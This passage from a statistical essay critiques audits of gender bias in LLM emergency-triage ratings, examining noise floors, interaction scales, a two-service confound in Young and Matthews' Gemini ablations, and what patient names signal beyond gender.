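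DeepSeek flipped on 12.0 percent of pairs with gender included, and not all of these 1,120 flips can be noise. Noise should disadvantage women and men equally often, and only about 355 of the flips went against the man, so at most about 710 flips, or 7.6 percent of pairs, can be noise. Nemotron changed its answer more often on identical blinded prompts than on full prompts with different genders, so its blinded rate cannot be the noise floor for the full prompts. The blinded rate may be higher because removing a patient's age leaves more borderline cases.

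Prompt length can also affect the noise in the scores. In a test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batches of 8 or 16 changed the scores at more than half of the steps when the text was 384 tokens long, and at none when it was 512 tokens long. The test used one small model on one type of chip, and the noise probably disappears at different lengths on other models and chips. Still, deleting a cue shortens the prompt, so it may change the noise as well as the gender information.

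### Additive on one scale, interacting on another

Even with no noise at all, the presence of an interaction can depend on the units. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each possible token a score. The difference between the scores of two tokens is their log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ if they are the only two options. Suppose the options are "urgent" and "non-urgent", and that the label "female" and the name "Keisha" each add exactly 1 to the log-odds of "non-urgent". On this scale the cues are perfectly additive. The probabilities depend on where the patient starts:

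| Probability with neither cue | With one cue | With both | Sum of separate increases (points) | Joint increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 28.0% | 15.0 | 23.0 |
| 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 46.2 | 38.1 |

For a patient who starts at 5 percent, one cue adds 7.5 points and both together add 23, so the joint effect is superadditive. At 50 percent, one cue adds 23 points and both add 38, which is subadditive. At 26.9 percent, the interaction is zero. The model combines the cues in the same way at all three starting points. An audit of mostly mild cases and an audit of mostly borderline ones could therefore report opposite interactions for the same model.

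Recording only the chosen answer distorts the results further. At temperature 0, the model answers "non-urgent" whenever that option has the higher score. If each cue raises that option's relative score by 1 and it starts 1.5 behind, one cue doesn't change the answer, but both together do. If it starts 0.5 behind, either cue is enough. The answers therefore show the "both cues needed" and "either cue sufficient" patterns from the previous section, even though the cues' effects on the score are purely additive.

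Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, saw the effect of this kind of threshold. They tested which pronouns six open models used for a person with a feature such as a moustache or long hair, and how much the choice shifted when the prompt mentioned gender or looked more like a test. The shifts were larger when they counted the pronouns the models wrote than when they used the probabilities the models assigned to those pronouns, because small changes in probability had switched the choice from one pronoun to another.

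Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which the share of correct answers falls more in one condition than in another as the delay increases from 5 to 20 seconds. Whether people forget faster in that condition depends on how the quality of a memory relates to the chance of a correct answer. Loftus drew four curves that could describe this relation. Under two of them, people forgot faster in that condition. Under the third, they forgot equally fast in both, and under the fourth, they forgot more slowly in that condition.

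Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves order. Loftus calls them crossover interactions, in which the ranking of one factor's levels depends on the level of the other factor. The model that penalises mismatches is an example, since a female label helps Keisha and hurts DeShawn. His definition also includes cases where the difference disappears at one level. If the label changes the mean rating for women's names but not for men's names, no such change of scale can create a difference for the men's names. Single yes-or-no answers can still hide a crossover interaction, because a threshold can give different scores the same answer.

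Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, call the other kind of interaction "removable" and list binary outcomes and scales with a floor or ceiling among the situations where it occurs. Triage levels have both a floor and a ceiling, so adding a second female cue cannot move a patient at level 5 any lower.

Epidemiologists usually measure interaction on either an additive or a multiplicative scale. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) use data on lung cancer, where the risk was 0.11 percent for people with neither exposure, 0.67 percent with asbestos alone, 0.95 percent with smoking alone and 4.50 percent with both. On the additive scale, the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 2.99 percentage points. On the multiplicative scale, the joint effect is smaller than the product of the separate effects. Asbestos alone multiplies the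 risk by 6.1 and smoking alone by 8.6, which gives a product of 53, but both together multiply it by 41.

VanderWeele and Knol add that if both exposures affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one of these two scales. Saying that label and name interact, without specifying a scale, therefore means little more than that both have an effect.

They recommend reporting both scales but argue that the additive one matters more for public health, because it shows where an intervention would help the most people. In the lung cancer data, removing asbestos from smokers' homes prevents more cases than removing it from non-smokers' homes, even though the risk ratio for asbestos is higher among non-smokers. The additive scale also suits a hospital that wants to know how many women a model would send to the back of the queue. Log-odds are often more natural for studying how the model combines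 the cues, because they are closer to the scores it computes.

### How noise imitates subadditivity

Flip rates have a further problem, which arises even when the cues add perfectly. Take a yes-or-no decision, let $q$ be the noise floor, and let $s$ be the share of cases in which a cue truly changes the decision. A pair shows a flip if there is a true change and no noise flip, or a noise flip and no true change. (If both happen, they cancel.) Assuming that the two are independent, the observed flip rate is

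$$r = s(1-q) + (1-s)q = q + s(1-2q)$$

Suppose the noise floor is 12 percent, about what DeepSeek-V3.1 showed on blinded prompts, and the label and the name each truly change 2 percent of cases. Swapping either one alone then gives a flip rate of $0.12 + 0.02 \times 0.76$, or about 13.5 percent. If the two cues change different cases, swapping both truly changes 4 percent of cases and gives a flip rate of about 15 percent. Someone who adds the two single-swap rates would expect 27 percent and wrongly conclude that the cues are strongly subadditive.

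The shortfall is 12 points, exactly the noise floor. This is true however large the real effects are. Writing $r_L$, $r_N$ and $r_{LN}$ for the three flip rates,

$$r_L + r_N - r_{LN} = q$$

because the sum on the left counts the noise twice and the combined rate counts it once. With five triage levels instead of two, noise cancels fewer true changes, but the shortfall is still close to $q$.

If the noise floor is known, the true rate can be calculated as $s = (r-q)/(1-2q)$. The result is sensitive to the value used for the noise floor. In this example, using 11 percent instead of 12 would give a true rate of 3.2 percent instead of 2.

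In this model, if the noise is the same in every condition, the combined rate cannot be lower than either single rate. If the measured combined rate is lower, the cues may have opposite effects for some patients and cancel out, or the runs may have had different noise floors.

Noise affects the directional ratio differently, by pulling it toward 1. Suppose label and name together truly disadvantage the woman in 300 pairs and the man in 100, so the ratio is 3 and the net count is 200. A 12 percent noise floor in about 6,700 pairs would add about 800 flips. If these split evenly between the two directions, the counts rise to 700 and 500, and the ratio drops to 1.4. The expected net count is still 200, though its standard error rises from about 20 to about 35. If noise also hides some of the true changes, the net count falls too, by roughly 13 percent in a yes-or-no decision with this noise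 floor, which is small compared with the fall in the ratio.

DeepSeek-V3.1 is a real case where the two measures disagree. When Young and Matthews asked it to reason step by step before choosing a level, the net count against women roughly doubled, from about 410 to 800, while its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35. The bias against women did not shrink, although the lower ratio makes it look smaller. The flip rate also rose, from 12.0 to 57.5 percent. Longer answers leave more room for noise, because a difference in any early token can change the rest of the reasoning. Without a noise floor for the step-by-step prompt, we can't tell how many of the extra flips are noise.

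### When rating and ranking disagree

Audits also differ in the task they give the model. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested a result from a benchmark on charitable aid, in which the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. They fixed their main test before collecting data and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The applications concerned hiring, lending and medical triage, and only the applicants' names indicated race and gender. The study used 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two genders, and paired every name with the same 12 profiles in each domain. Each model gave ratings from 1 to 5, yes-or-no decisions, and rankings of four candidates with ties allowed.

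The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. They covered three domains, three formats and four applicant groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female). The difference between rating and ranking for women was within 0.03 standard deviations of zero in all three domains, with intervals of about 0.17 either way.

The formats still gave different results. In hiring, applicants with Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than those with White names, with a 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The difference was not significant after correction, but it was in the same direction as in the earlier study and about half as large. The rankings showed no clear difference, with a gap of 0.03 positions and an interval from −0.15 to 0.20. Every model declared a tie every time when the four candidates had identical profiles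 apart from their names, and also when they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. An audit made up of such comparisons would have shown perfect equality but given no information about the effects of race or gender, so the ranking results come from sets in which the candidates' quality also varied.

The formats also differed in sensitivity. The table gives the smallest difference between Black and White names that each format had an 80 percent chance of detecting.

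| Domain and format | Smallest detectable difference | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | 0.064 points | 0.05 |
| Hiring, yes or no | 0.467 percentage points | 0.01 |
| Hiring, ranking | 0.251 positions | 0.22 |
| Hiring, ranking with 3,000 extra requests | 0.074 positions | 0.07 |
| Lending, rating | 0.042 points | 0.04 |
| Lending, ranking | 0.132 positions | 0.12 |
| Triage, rating | 0.026 points | 0.02 |
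| Triage, ranking | 0.232 positions | 0.21 |

In triage, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would probably be detected in the ratings but not in the rankings. A reader could mistake that mismatch for an interaction between race and format. Vohra and Ravikiran checked the rankings by planting disparities of known size in the triage data. Planted disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 were estimated at 0.48 and 0.19, clearly above zero. Those of 0.10 and 0.05 were estimated at 0.08 and 0.03, with intervals that included zero.

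For hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant ranking penalty for Black names, and extra requests added after they saw the first result let them rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions. That limit is below the largest ranking gap in the aid study, which was 0.067 positions for Asian names. The lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to exclude a penalty of that size. Vohra and Ravikiran also acknowledge that temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers and that their limits do not account for variation between runs.

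One side experiment appeared to find a large racial gap. With a reworded instruction, Black names scored 0.32 points lower relative to White names. But the schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the other applications. On the same applications, the effect of the wording was −0.01.

### What to report

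Better reporting would easily fix most of these problems. If a paper reports the mean outcome in all four cells, $Y(f,F)$, $Y(m,F)$, $Y(f,M)$ and $Y(m,M)$, readers can calculate the interaction in percentage points, risk ratios or log-odds. For swaps, it should report the number of flips in each direction, since readers can't get the net count from a flip rate or a ratio alone. Where the provider exposes token probabilities, they show shifts too small to change an answer.

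Measuring the noise floor requires extra runs for every model and every condition. These must use the same server and should preferably be mixed in with the main runs so that the load is similar. A few hundred repeats are enough to show that a noise floor is near zero, but too few to subtract a high one accurately. At a noise floor of 12 percent, 500 repeated prompts leave a margin of error of almost 3 percentage points, which is larger than the 2 percent effects in the example. Repeating the prompts for all 9,346 pairs would reduce the margin to about 0.7 points.

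A claim about additivity needs a baseline, an outcome and a scale. For example, another team can check the claim that, starting from a male label and a man's name, the two female cues together raise the probability of a non-urgent rating by less than the sum of their separate effects.

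## The emergency triage experiment that separated label from name

In the triage audit behind the Keisha and DeShawn example, Young and Matthews changed the gender label and the name together in 9,346 cases. For two of the five models, they then changed one cue at a time and concluded that the same bias against women had opposite causes in the two models. Their published figures also fit a simpler explanation, and the comparison that would distinguish the two explanations is missing.

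### From hospital records to test cases

Young and Matthews used real patient records from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of about 425,000 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department between 2011 and 2019. They kept adults with a valid triage level and a recorded complaint, and excluded obstetric visits and patients who left before being seen. They then drew 9,368 cases, balanced across the five triage levels and eight types of complaint, from the remaining 407,428 visits. The most urgent level makes up 16.8 percent of the sample but only 5.9 percent of the visits, so the results describe the models under test conditions, not the error rate a hospital would see.

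Each patient's age, gender, race, vital signs, complaint and medications come from the records. The database contains no names, so Young and Matthews randomly assigned each patient a first name from a pool of 20 that matched the patient's gender and race. A Black woman, for example, might be called Keisha or Aaliyah. The names were chosen with the help of US Social Security and census data. Random assignment has an advantage over using real names, which might be related to a patient's background or health.

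Each case then got a twin of the other gender, with a new label and a new name. Twenty-two cases with sex-linked complaints got no twin, which left the 9,346 pairs. The five models gave 374,275 answers in total, rating all the cases at temperature 0 under four prompts: a plain instruction, a request for step-by-step reasoning, an instruction to ignore demographics, and a blinded version.

Young and Matthews describe the task as assigning a triage level from text, not as triage itself, because a nurse at the door also sees how a patient looks, walks and breathes.

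### Where the bias appears

Under the plain prompt, two models disadvantaged women clearly more often than men. The F/M ratio was 2.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1 (95 percent interval 1.90 to 2.44) and 1.34 for Gemini-3-Flash (1.19 to 1.52). Chest pain produced the largest imbalance in both. DeepSeek gave the less urgent level to the woman in 91 chest pain pairs and to the man in 10, and those pairs account for about a fifth of its net count against women. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83.

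The bias also varied with age:

| Age of patient | Gemini-3-Flash F/M | DeepSeek-V3.1 F/M |
|---|---|---|
| 18–44 | 0.91 | 1.87 |
| 45–64 | 1.66 | 2.90 |
| 65 and over | 2.13 | 1.97 |

In human care of heart attacks, younger women fare worst compared with men of their age. As Young and Matthews point out, the rise in Gemini's ratio is contrary to this pattern, so Gemini didn't simply reproduce the best-known human bias.

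They also call their bias "substantially larger" than the one Guerra-Adames and colleagues found in more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux. In that study, a model rated identical cases as less severe about 2.1 percent more often when the patient was a woman. But a ratio of 2.15 is not comparable to a difference of 2.1 percent. The net counts, 1.7 percent of pairs for Gemini and 4.4 percent for DeepSeek, are more comparable. By that measure, Gemini's bias is about the same size as the French result, and DeepSeek's is about twice as large.

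Telling the models to ignore demographics had mixed effects. Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10, but DeepSeek's barely changed, from 2.15 to 2.12. Flip rates rose from 12.7 to 34.3 percent for Mistral-Small-3.2 and from 9.9 to 38.1 percent for GPT-4.1-Nano. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered agreement with the hospital's own triage levels in all five models, and Gemini put 93 percent of patients in the most urgent level.

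DeepSeek would have passed one common fairness check. Young and Matthews compared the shares of women and men at each predicted level whom the hospital later admitted, and the largest gap was 1.3 percentage points. DeepSeek's levels predict admission about equally well for women and men, even though the model more often gives the same patient a less urgent level when the patient is described as a woman.

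### Changing one cue at a time

Young and Matthews ran three further conditions on Gemini and DeepSeek, the two models with a clear bias against women. In the label-only condition, they swapped "female" and "male", changed the pronouns to match, and kept the name. In the name-only condition, they replaced the name with another associated with the same gender and race, such as Aaliyah for Keisha. In the third condition, which they call age-preserving blind, they removed the name and gender but kept the age. They compared each new answer with the model's answer to the original case.

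| Change | Gemini flip rate (%) | Gemini F/M | DeepSeek flip rate (%) | DeepSeek F/M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and name together | 11.7 | 1.34 | 12.0 | 2.15 |
| Label only | 19.2 | 1.00 | 11.0 | 1.57 |
| Name only, same gender | 18.5 | 0.82 | 9.9 | 1.02 |
| Name and gender removed, age kept | 18.0 | 0.95 | 12.9 | 1.25 |

With Gemini, changing the label alone or changing Keisha to Aaliyah each altered more answers than changing the label and name together. Young and Matthews call the lower combined flip rate subadditive and attribute it to stabilisation. They argue that "Keisha, male" gives the model conflicting signals, which makes its answer unstable, while the name in "DeShawn, male" confirms the label.

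They also conclude from the ratios that the bias belongs "to the integrated representation of a gendered patient identity" rather than to the label or the name. Swapping only the label moved Gemini's answers equally often in both directions, and swapping only the name leaned slightly against men. Only the combined swap disadvantaged women. Their 500 repeated cases gave a noise floor of 0.4 percent, which seems to rule out chance as the source of flip rates near 19 percent.

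DeepSeek seems to show the opposite pattern. Changing the label alone was enough to disadvantage women, with a ratio of 1.57, while same-gender names did not change the direction. Some bias also seemed to remain after both cues were removed. Removing name and gender lowered the ratio from 2.15 to 1.25, and it reached 1.00 only under the fully blinded prompt, which also removes age. Young and Matthews infer that age, alone or together with the clinical details, accounts for the remaining bias.

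If Young and Matthews are right, a hospital could not choose one remedy for both models, because neutralising the label would address the source of DeepSeek's bias but might do little for Gemini's. They also note that a study of a single model could not establish how gender bias works in language models generally.

The objections below are inferences from the figures and methods that Young and Matthews published, not objections they raised themselves. New data could overturn these inferences.

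### Whether the name matters on its own

The audit did not include the comparison needed to show that Gemini's bias emerges only from the combination of label and name. Gemini never rated Keisha's case as "DeShawn, 59-year-old female", and the 0.82 from same-gender names can't substitute for that result. Gemini might give more urgent levels to patients with men's names, whatever the label.

Subtracting the label-only effect from the combined effect estimates this missing name effect, by the identity for swaps given earlier. Flip rates and ratios are enough to reconstruct approximate net counts against women. The table shows 95 percent margins for sampling error. The margins in the last row are upper limits because both comparisons share the same original answers.

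| Net count against women | Gemini-3-Flash | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label and name together | 160 ± 65 | 410 ± 65 |
| Label only | 0 ± 83 | 228 ± 63 |
| Name to the other gender, by subtraction | 160 ± 106 | 180 ± 90 |

On these figures, names disadvantage women about equally in both models, while the label has a clear effect in DeepSeek and none on average in Gemini. Gemini would then be responding to the name and DeepSeek to both the name and the label, which is a much smaller difference than if the two models worked by opposite mechanisms.

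A bias that needs both female cues also fits Gemini's label result poorly. With such a bias, the label-only swap should show about half the combined count, or 80. The reconstructed count is 0 with a margin of 83, which only just includes 80, so an ordinary name effect fits better.

The zero result does not rule out an interaction, because Young and Matthews pooled women's and men's cases, and opposite label effects in the two groups would cancel out. Reporting the label-only results separately for each group would partly check for this and would require no new answers from the models.

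A weak label effect in Gemini-3-Flash may not carry over to later versions. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, varied only the stated gender and age of a patient with headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. With 30 runs per condition on Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, Wong found a marked gender difference in triage that affected young women, the age group in which Gemini-3-Flash had shown no bias against women. The study tested only one set of symptoms, but it shows that a gender label can affect triage without a name.

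The swap identity holds for mean scores, but subtraction can fail for net counts because they record only the direction of each change. Suppose a patient gets level 3 as "Keisha, female", level 2 as "Keisha, male" and level 1 as "DeShawn, male". The label-only swap and the combined swap each count as one flip against the woman, even though the combined swap moved the patient by two levels. Subtraction then gives a name effect of zero, although changing the name moved the patient by one level. The estimates above are sound only if swaps rarely move a patient by more than one level. Both changes in the 500 repeated cases were single-level, which supports this assumption, but two changes are very little evidence.

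Counts and means can lead to different conclusions. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) tested how models allocate medical care between two people and how their choice shifts with facts such as caring for a relative. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest average shift in probability of any model and attribute when the second person was a caregiver, yet its decision flipped in only 19 percent of those cases, compared with 81 percent for GPT-5-mini. DeepSeek's initial probability was often further from the decision threshold, so a large shift did not always change its decision. Mean triage levels for every condition in the audit would remove this uncertainty.

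### Two services for one model

Gemini's high flip rates may come from a change of service rather than from names or labels. Young and Matthews obtained Gemini's original answers through Ollama Cloud and its ablation answers through OpenRouter, two companies that give access to many models. The combined swap compares two answers from the same service, while each of Gemini's other three comparisons compares an answer from OpenRouter with one from Ollama Cloud. All of DeepSeek's answers came through Ollama Cloud.

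The three ablations make very different changes but produced similar flip rates of 19.2, 18.5 and 18.0 percent. The idea that a matching name stabilises the model's output can explain only the label-only result. "Aaliyah, 59-year-old female" is as coherent as "Keisha, 59-year-old female", so the name-only swap should have been stable, and the age-preserving version has no name to conflict with the label. It would also be odd if swapping one Black woman's name for another changed the model's decisions more often than changing the patient from a woman to a man. All three conditions do, however, share the change of service.

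As a rough calculation, suppose the two services disagree on 16 percent of unchanged cases. By the formula for noisy flips in the previous section, the label would need to change only about 5 percent of answers to produce a flip rate of 19.2 percent, and the same-gender name would need to change only about 4 percent. Both are below the 11.7 percent for the combined swap, so the apparent subadditivity would disappear. DeepSeek, which had no change of service, does not show this pattern, as its combined rate of 12.0 percent is slightly above the 11.0 and 9.9 percent for the single changes.

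Young and Matthews list the use of two services among their limitations but expect only minor differences, since both ran at temperature 0. Gemini was very consistent within each service, changing 0.4 percent of answers between repeat runs on OpenRouter and 0.5 percent between blinded twins on Ollama Cloud. But consistency within each service doesn't show that the two services would give the same answers.

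Earlier work has found disagreement of this size. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models on six serving programs. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same, set the temperature to 0 and sent one request at a time. The choice of program changed one model's score on a set of school mathematics problems by 16.6 percentage points. In the same test, Ollama and the reference program gave different answers to 27 percent of the questions. Most differences were much smaller, and the choice of program affected reasoning models more than others. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) also found that the serving program and generation settings can change a model's results on the same benchmark.

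For Gemini the cause is probably different, because Google has not released the model's weights. Both services presumably forward requests to Google, so the difference would lie in the settings they send. One candidate is the reasoning level. Young and Matthews classify Gemini-3-Flash as a non-reasoning model, but according to Google Cloud's *Get started with Gemini 3*, it reasons before answering by default, at its highest level. Ollama labels the version in the main runs a "thinking" model. OpenRouter's *reasoning tokens* describes separate defaults for whether a model reasons and how much. The audit's list of settings includes temperature, answer length and retries, but not reasoning level. If one service let Gemini reason at length and the other did not, the ablations in effect compared two different models. Google Cloud also strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 for Gemini 3 and warns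 that lower values can cause loops and worse answers.

OpenRouter requests also failed unevenly across the ablations, with one failure in the label-only condition, 7,303 in the name-only condition and 13,035 in the age-preserving condition. Retries eventually succeeded in every case. These failures can't explain the high flip rates, since the condition with one failure had the highest rate.

A change of service distorts net counts less than flip rates. If OpenRouter's answers are generally less urgent, the altered version of each case will seem to be triaged less urgently, which is the male version in women's cases and the female version in men's cases. With equal numbers of women and men, the two errors cancel. If the sample contained 53.8 percent women, like the hospital's visits, at most about 140 flips would remain in Gemini's label-only count. That many would matter, but a typical shift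 would leave far fewer. Splitting Gemini's results by the patient's gender would make the problem worse, because the error has opposite signs in the two groups and would look exactly like an interaction between label and name.

Young and Matthews may already have the data to test whether the difference between services explains the ablation flips. They ran 500 unaltered cases on OpenRouter to measure the noise floor, and they had rated the same cases on Ollama Cloud in the main audit. The service explains most of the flips if the two sets of answers differ in about 16 percent of cases, and almost none if they differ in 1 percent. With 500 cases, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, small enough to distinguish these results.

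### DeepSeek's noisy answers and steady direction

DeepSeek's flip rates have a different problem. The rate on fully blinded pairs, whose two texts appear to be identical, was 11.9 percent, almost the same as the 12.0 percent with gender and name included.

Gemini's noise floor of 0.4 percent is a poor guide to DeepSeek's. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a 2026 study of models that grade answers, two OpenAI models changed their verdicts between repeat runs at temperature 0 at rates of 2.8 and 7.9 percent. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the noise of six models that made a series of clinical decisions about 16 invented patients. At default settings the rates ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent, and the highest and lowest came from the two smallest models whose size was known. They found that none of the earlier audits they reviewed, including this triage experiment,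 reported a noise floor for each decision beside its flip rates.

DeepSeek's changes did, however, lean in one direction when gender was included, with a ratio of 2.15. Between blinded twins the ratio was 1.00 (interval 0.89 to 1.13), as expected from chance. Nearly all the flips could still be noise despite the imbalance, because some cases are borderline.

If a model rates a patient urgent in half of all runs, two runs of the same prompt disagree half the time, equally often in each direction. If it instead rates the female version urgent in 40 percent of runs and the male version in 60 percent, the two versions disagree 52 percent of the time. Only the man is rated urgent in 36 percent of comparisons, and only the woman in 16 percent. The flip rate barely changes, but the ratio of flips against the woman to flips against the man rises from 1 to 2.25. If 23 percent of patients were like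 this and the rest were completely stable, identical prompts would flip in 11.5 percent of pairs and gendered prompts in 12.0 percent, with a net count of about 430. DeepSeek's figures were 11.9 percent, 12.0 percent and 410.

According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, the expected flip rate for any yes-or-no outcome is the average noise floor of the two prompts plus the square of the difference between their probabilities. A difference of 10 percentage points adds only 1 point to the flip rate, so a flip rate no higher than the noise floor is not evidence of fairness. The earlier limit of about 710 noise flips for DeepSeek assumed that noise and gender change different answers. But here both affect the same borderline answers, so nearly all the flips could be noise even if the direction of the gender effect is real.

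DeepSeek's rates of 11.0, 9.9 and 12.9 percent in the ablation are therefore very weak evidence about its sensitivity to labels or names. The same-gender name swap may have had no effect. The label-only ratio of 1.57 is more informative, because balanced noise would be very unlikely to produce roughly 630 flips against women and 400 against men. This supports the conclusion that DeepSeek reacts to the label, although the blinded prompts lack an age and may be noisier or less noisy than the full ones.

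### Ratios without a female and a male version

An F/M ratio requires a female version and a male version of each case. In the name-only condition, both versions of Keisha's case describe a woman. Young and Matthews describe this ratio as an asymmetry within same-gender substitutions, not as bias between women and men. But they still use the 0.82 as the name's contribution when they argue that the combined effect is more than its parts.

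The researchers don't explain how they assigned flips to the two sides. Presumably they kept the rule that works for label-only swaps, where the original is the female version in women's cases and the altered prompt is the female version in men's cases. With names drawn at random from one pool, the expected ratio would then be 1 for every model. DeepSeek's ratio of 1.02 fits this, but Gemini's is 0.82, with an interval that excludes 1, which suggests that something other than the names differed between the original and altered runs. A change of service could have caused this if it affected women's and men's cases unequally. Under another counting rule, the ratio might depend on how many women and men were in the sample and how borderline their cases were. In either case, 0.82 does not measure how Gemini treats women's names compared with men's.

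The case for age as a remaining channel depends on the age-preserving condition, which raises a similar difficulty. The models gave one answer per case in this condition, and Young and Matthews compared it with the answer to the original. DeepSeek's ratio of 1.25 comes from comparing a patient whose gender is stated with the same patient whose gender is unstated, while the 1.00 under full blinding comes from comparing two blinded twins. The two conditions therefore differ in what is compared as well as in whether age is included.

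Twins also have the same age. With name and gender removed, their prompts are identical whether or not they include "59-year-old", so age cannot make a model treat one twin worse than the other. The 1.25 is better understood as part of the original bias, measured from a neutral starting point. Women's and men's cases show the effects of adding female and male cues, respectively, to a neutral patient. Under the presumed counting rule, each set of cases covers about half the distance from woman to man, so the combined count of 410 would by itself lead to about 205 in this condition. The reconstructed count is about 134, with a margin of 68, which is at the edge of what one would expect if age played no special part.

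The effect of the gender cues seems to depend on age, since DeepSeek's ratio was highest for patients aged 45 to 64. That is different from age transmitting a bias once the cues are removed.

Blinded twins are identical, so the drop in DeepSeek's ratio to 1.00 doesn't show how well blinding works on real patients. Blinding also reduced agreement with the hospital's triage levels, which Young and Matthews measured by weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa fell from 0.598 to 0.584 for Gemini, from 0.535 to 0.446 for DeepSeek and from 0.436 to 0.208 for Nemotron-3-Super. Part of that loss probably comes from hiding the patient's age, which a nurse would want to know.

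### The rerun that would settle it

Young and Matthews suggest extending their ablation to the three remaining models and to newer ones, but the same conditions would again leave out the other-gender name. A better experiment would start with the same 9,346 cases and the same two models.

For each case, the researchers draw one woman's name and one man's name from the pools for the patient's race and use those two names throughout. They write the case as "Keisha, female", "Keisha, male", "DeShawn, female" and "DeShawn, male", with pronouns that match the label. A fifth version replaces the original name with another of the same gender. They send each version to the model twice. All requests for a given model go through one service, with a fixed model version, reasoning level and temperature, and in random order so that a busy hour on the server affects all versions alike. This takes 93,460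 answers per model, and the total for both models is about half that of the main audit.

The repeats and random order follow the procedure that Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend. They also advise testing at the settings a hospital would use, because a model can behave differently at temperature 0 than it does with some randomness. For Gemini, a hospital would probably use Google's recommended temperature of 1.0.

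The main results would be the mean triage level and the share of patients rated urgent in each of the four cells, then the label effect for each name, the name effect for each label, and the interaction between label and name. The explanations predict different outcomes. In the table, $C$ is the combined effect of label and name for a given model.

| Explanation | What the rerun should find |
|---|---|
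| Gemini reacts to the name alone | Name effect close to $C$ under both labels; label effects and interaction near zero |
| Gemini's bias needs both female cues | Label effect close to $C$ with a woman's name and zero with a man's; interaction close to $C$ |
| A matching name stabilises Gemini | More disagreement between repeat runs for "Keisha, male" and "DeShawn, female" than for matched versions; label-only flips still more frequent than combined flips |
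| The change of service caused Gemini's extra flips | Label-only and same-gender name flips no more frequent than combined flips |
| DeepSeek reacts to the label alone | Label effect close to $C$ with both names; name effects near zero |
| DeepSeek reacts to label and name | Label effect of roughly 55 percent of $C$ and name effect of roughly 45 percent |

The sample is large enough to distinguish an interaction as large as $C$ from none, though only just for Gemini. If most changes are by one level, the published net counts imply that $C$ is about 0.017 triage levels for Gemini and 0.044 for DeepSeek. If each label swap flips 12 percent of cases and the flips under the two names are unrelated, a single pass through the cases would measure the interaction to within about 0.010 levels. The second pass would narrow that margin further wherever the flips are mostly noise. For Gemini, an interaction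 half as large as $C$ could still go undetected.

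## What a name tells a model besides gender

The proposed rerun would compare results for Keisha and DeShawn under the same label and count the difference as the effect of a woman's name. But the two names differ in more than gender. One may be more common, suggest a later decade of birth or a poorer family, or take up more tokens. Changing the name is therefore a bundled treatment, meaning that it alters several things at once, and the experiment measures their combined effect.

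Concluding that the model is responding to gender takes a further assumption. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, spell it out. Let $Z$ be the wording that the researcher varies (here, a woman's or a man's name), and let $B_i$ be what reader $i$ believes about everything other than the attribute of interest. Information equivalence requires

$$B_i(Z=1) = B_i(Z=0)$$

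for every reader. If changing the name also changes what the reader believes about age or income, the measured effect need not resemble the effect of gender. Random assignment guarantees that the name caused the difference, but not that gender did.

Dafoe and colleagues tested the assumption on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country developing nuclear weapons. Half read that the country was a democracy and half that it was not. In the basic version, this one detail shifted every background belief the researchers measured. Those told it was a democracy were more likely to think that the country was rich, mostly Christian and a trading partner of the United States. Dafoe and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers know which attributes go together in the real world and infer the others from the one they are given. Language models learn from human writing, so they have probably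 picked up many of the same associations.

Stating the background details helped only with those details and closely related ones. A story in which chance decided the matter worked better. In the story, an assassin's bullet either killed the president, which led to a dictatorship, or only wounded him. This is hard to do with names. A prompt could include the detail that a computer had assigned every patient a random alias, but then "Keisha" would no longer be a sign of the patient's gender either.

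Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that researchers should treat race as a collection of elements that can be separated. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’ featured on Vox*, quotes the news site's examples of skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status. Sen and Wasow propose two designs: measuring the effect of exposure to a racial cue, or varying one element within a group. For gender, the first design is an ordinary name swap, and the second might compare two women's names that differ mainly in social class. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* objects that neither this account nor its main rivals fit the way researchers test for discrimination, even in designs as simple as Bertrand and Mullainathan's.

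### What people infer from names

The best evidence on what names signal to people concerns race. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked 7,881 Americans which race they associated with names from a list of 200. In the New York birth records used for the study, about 92 percent of the boys named DaQuan and of those named Jabari had Black mothers, but only 12.8 percent of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 56.8 percent of the Jabaris' mothers. Respondents were less likely to perceive a name as Black if it was more common among highly educated Black mothers (Jalen, Nia) than if it was more common among less educated ones (DaShawn, Tanisha).

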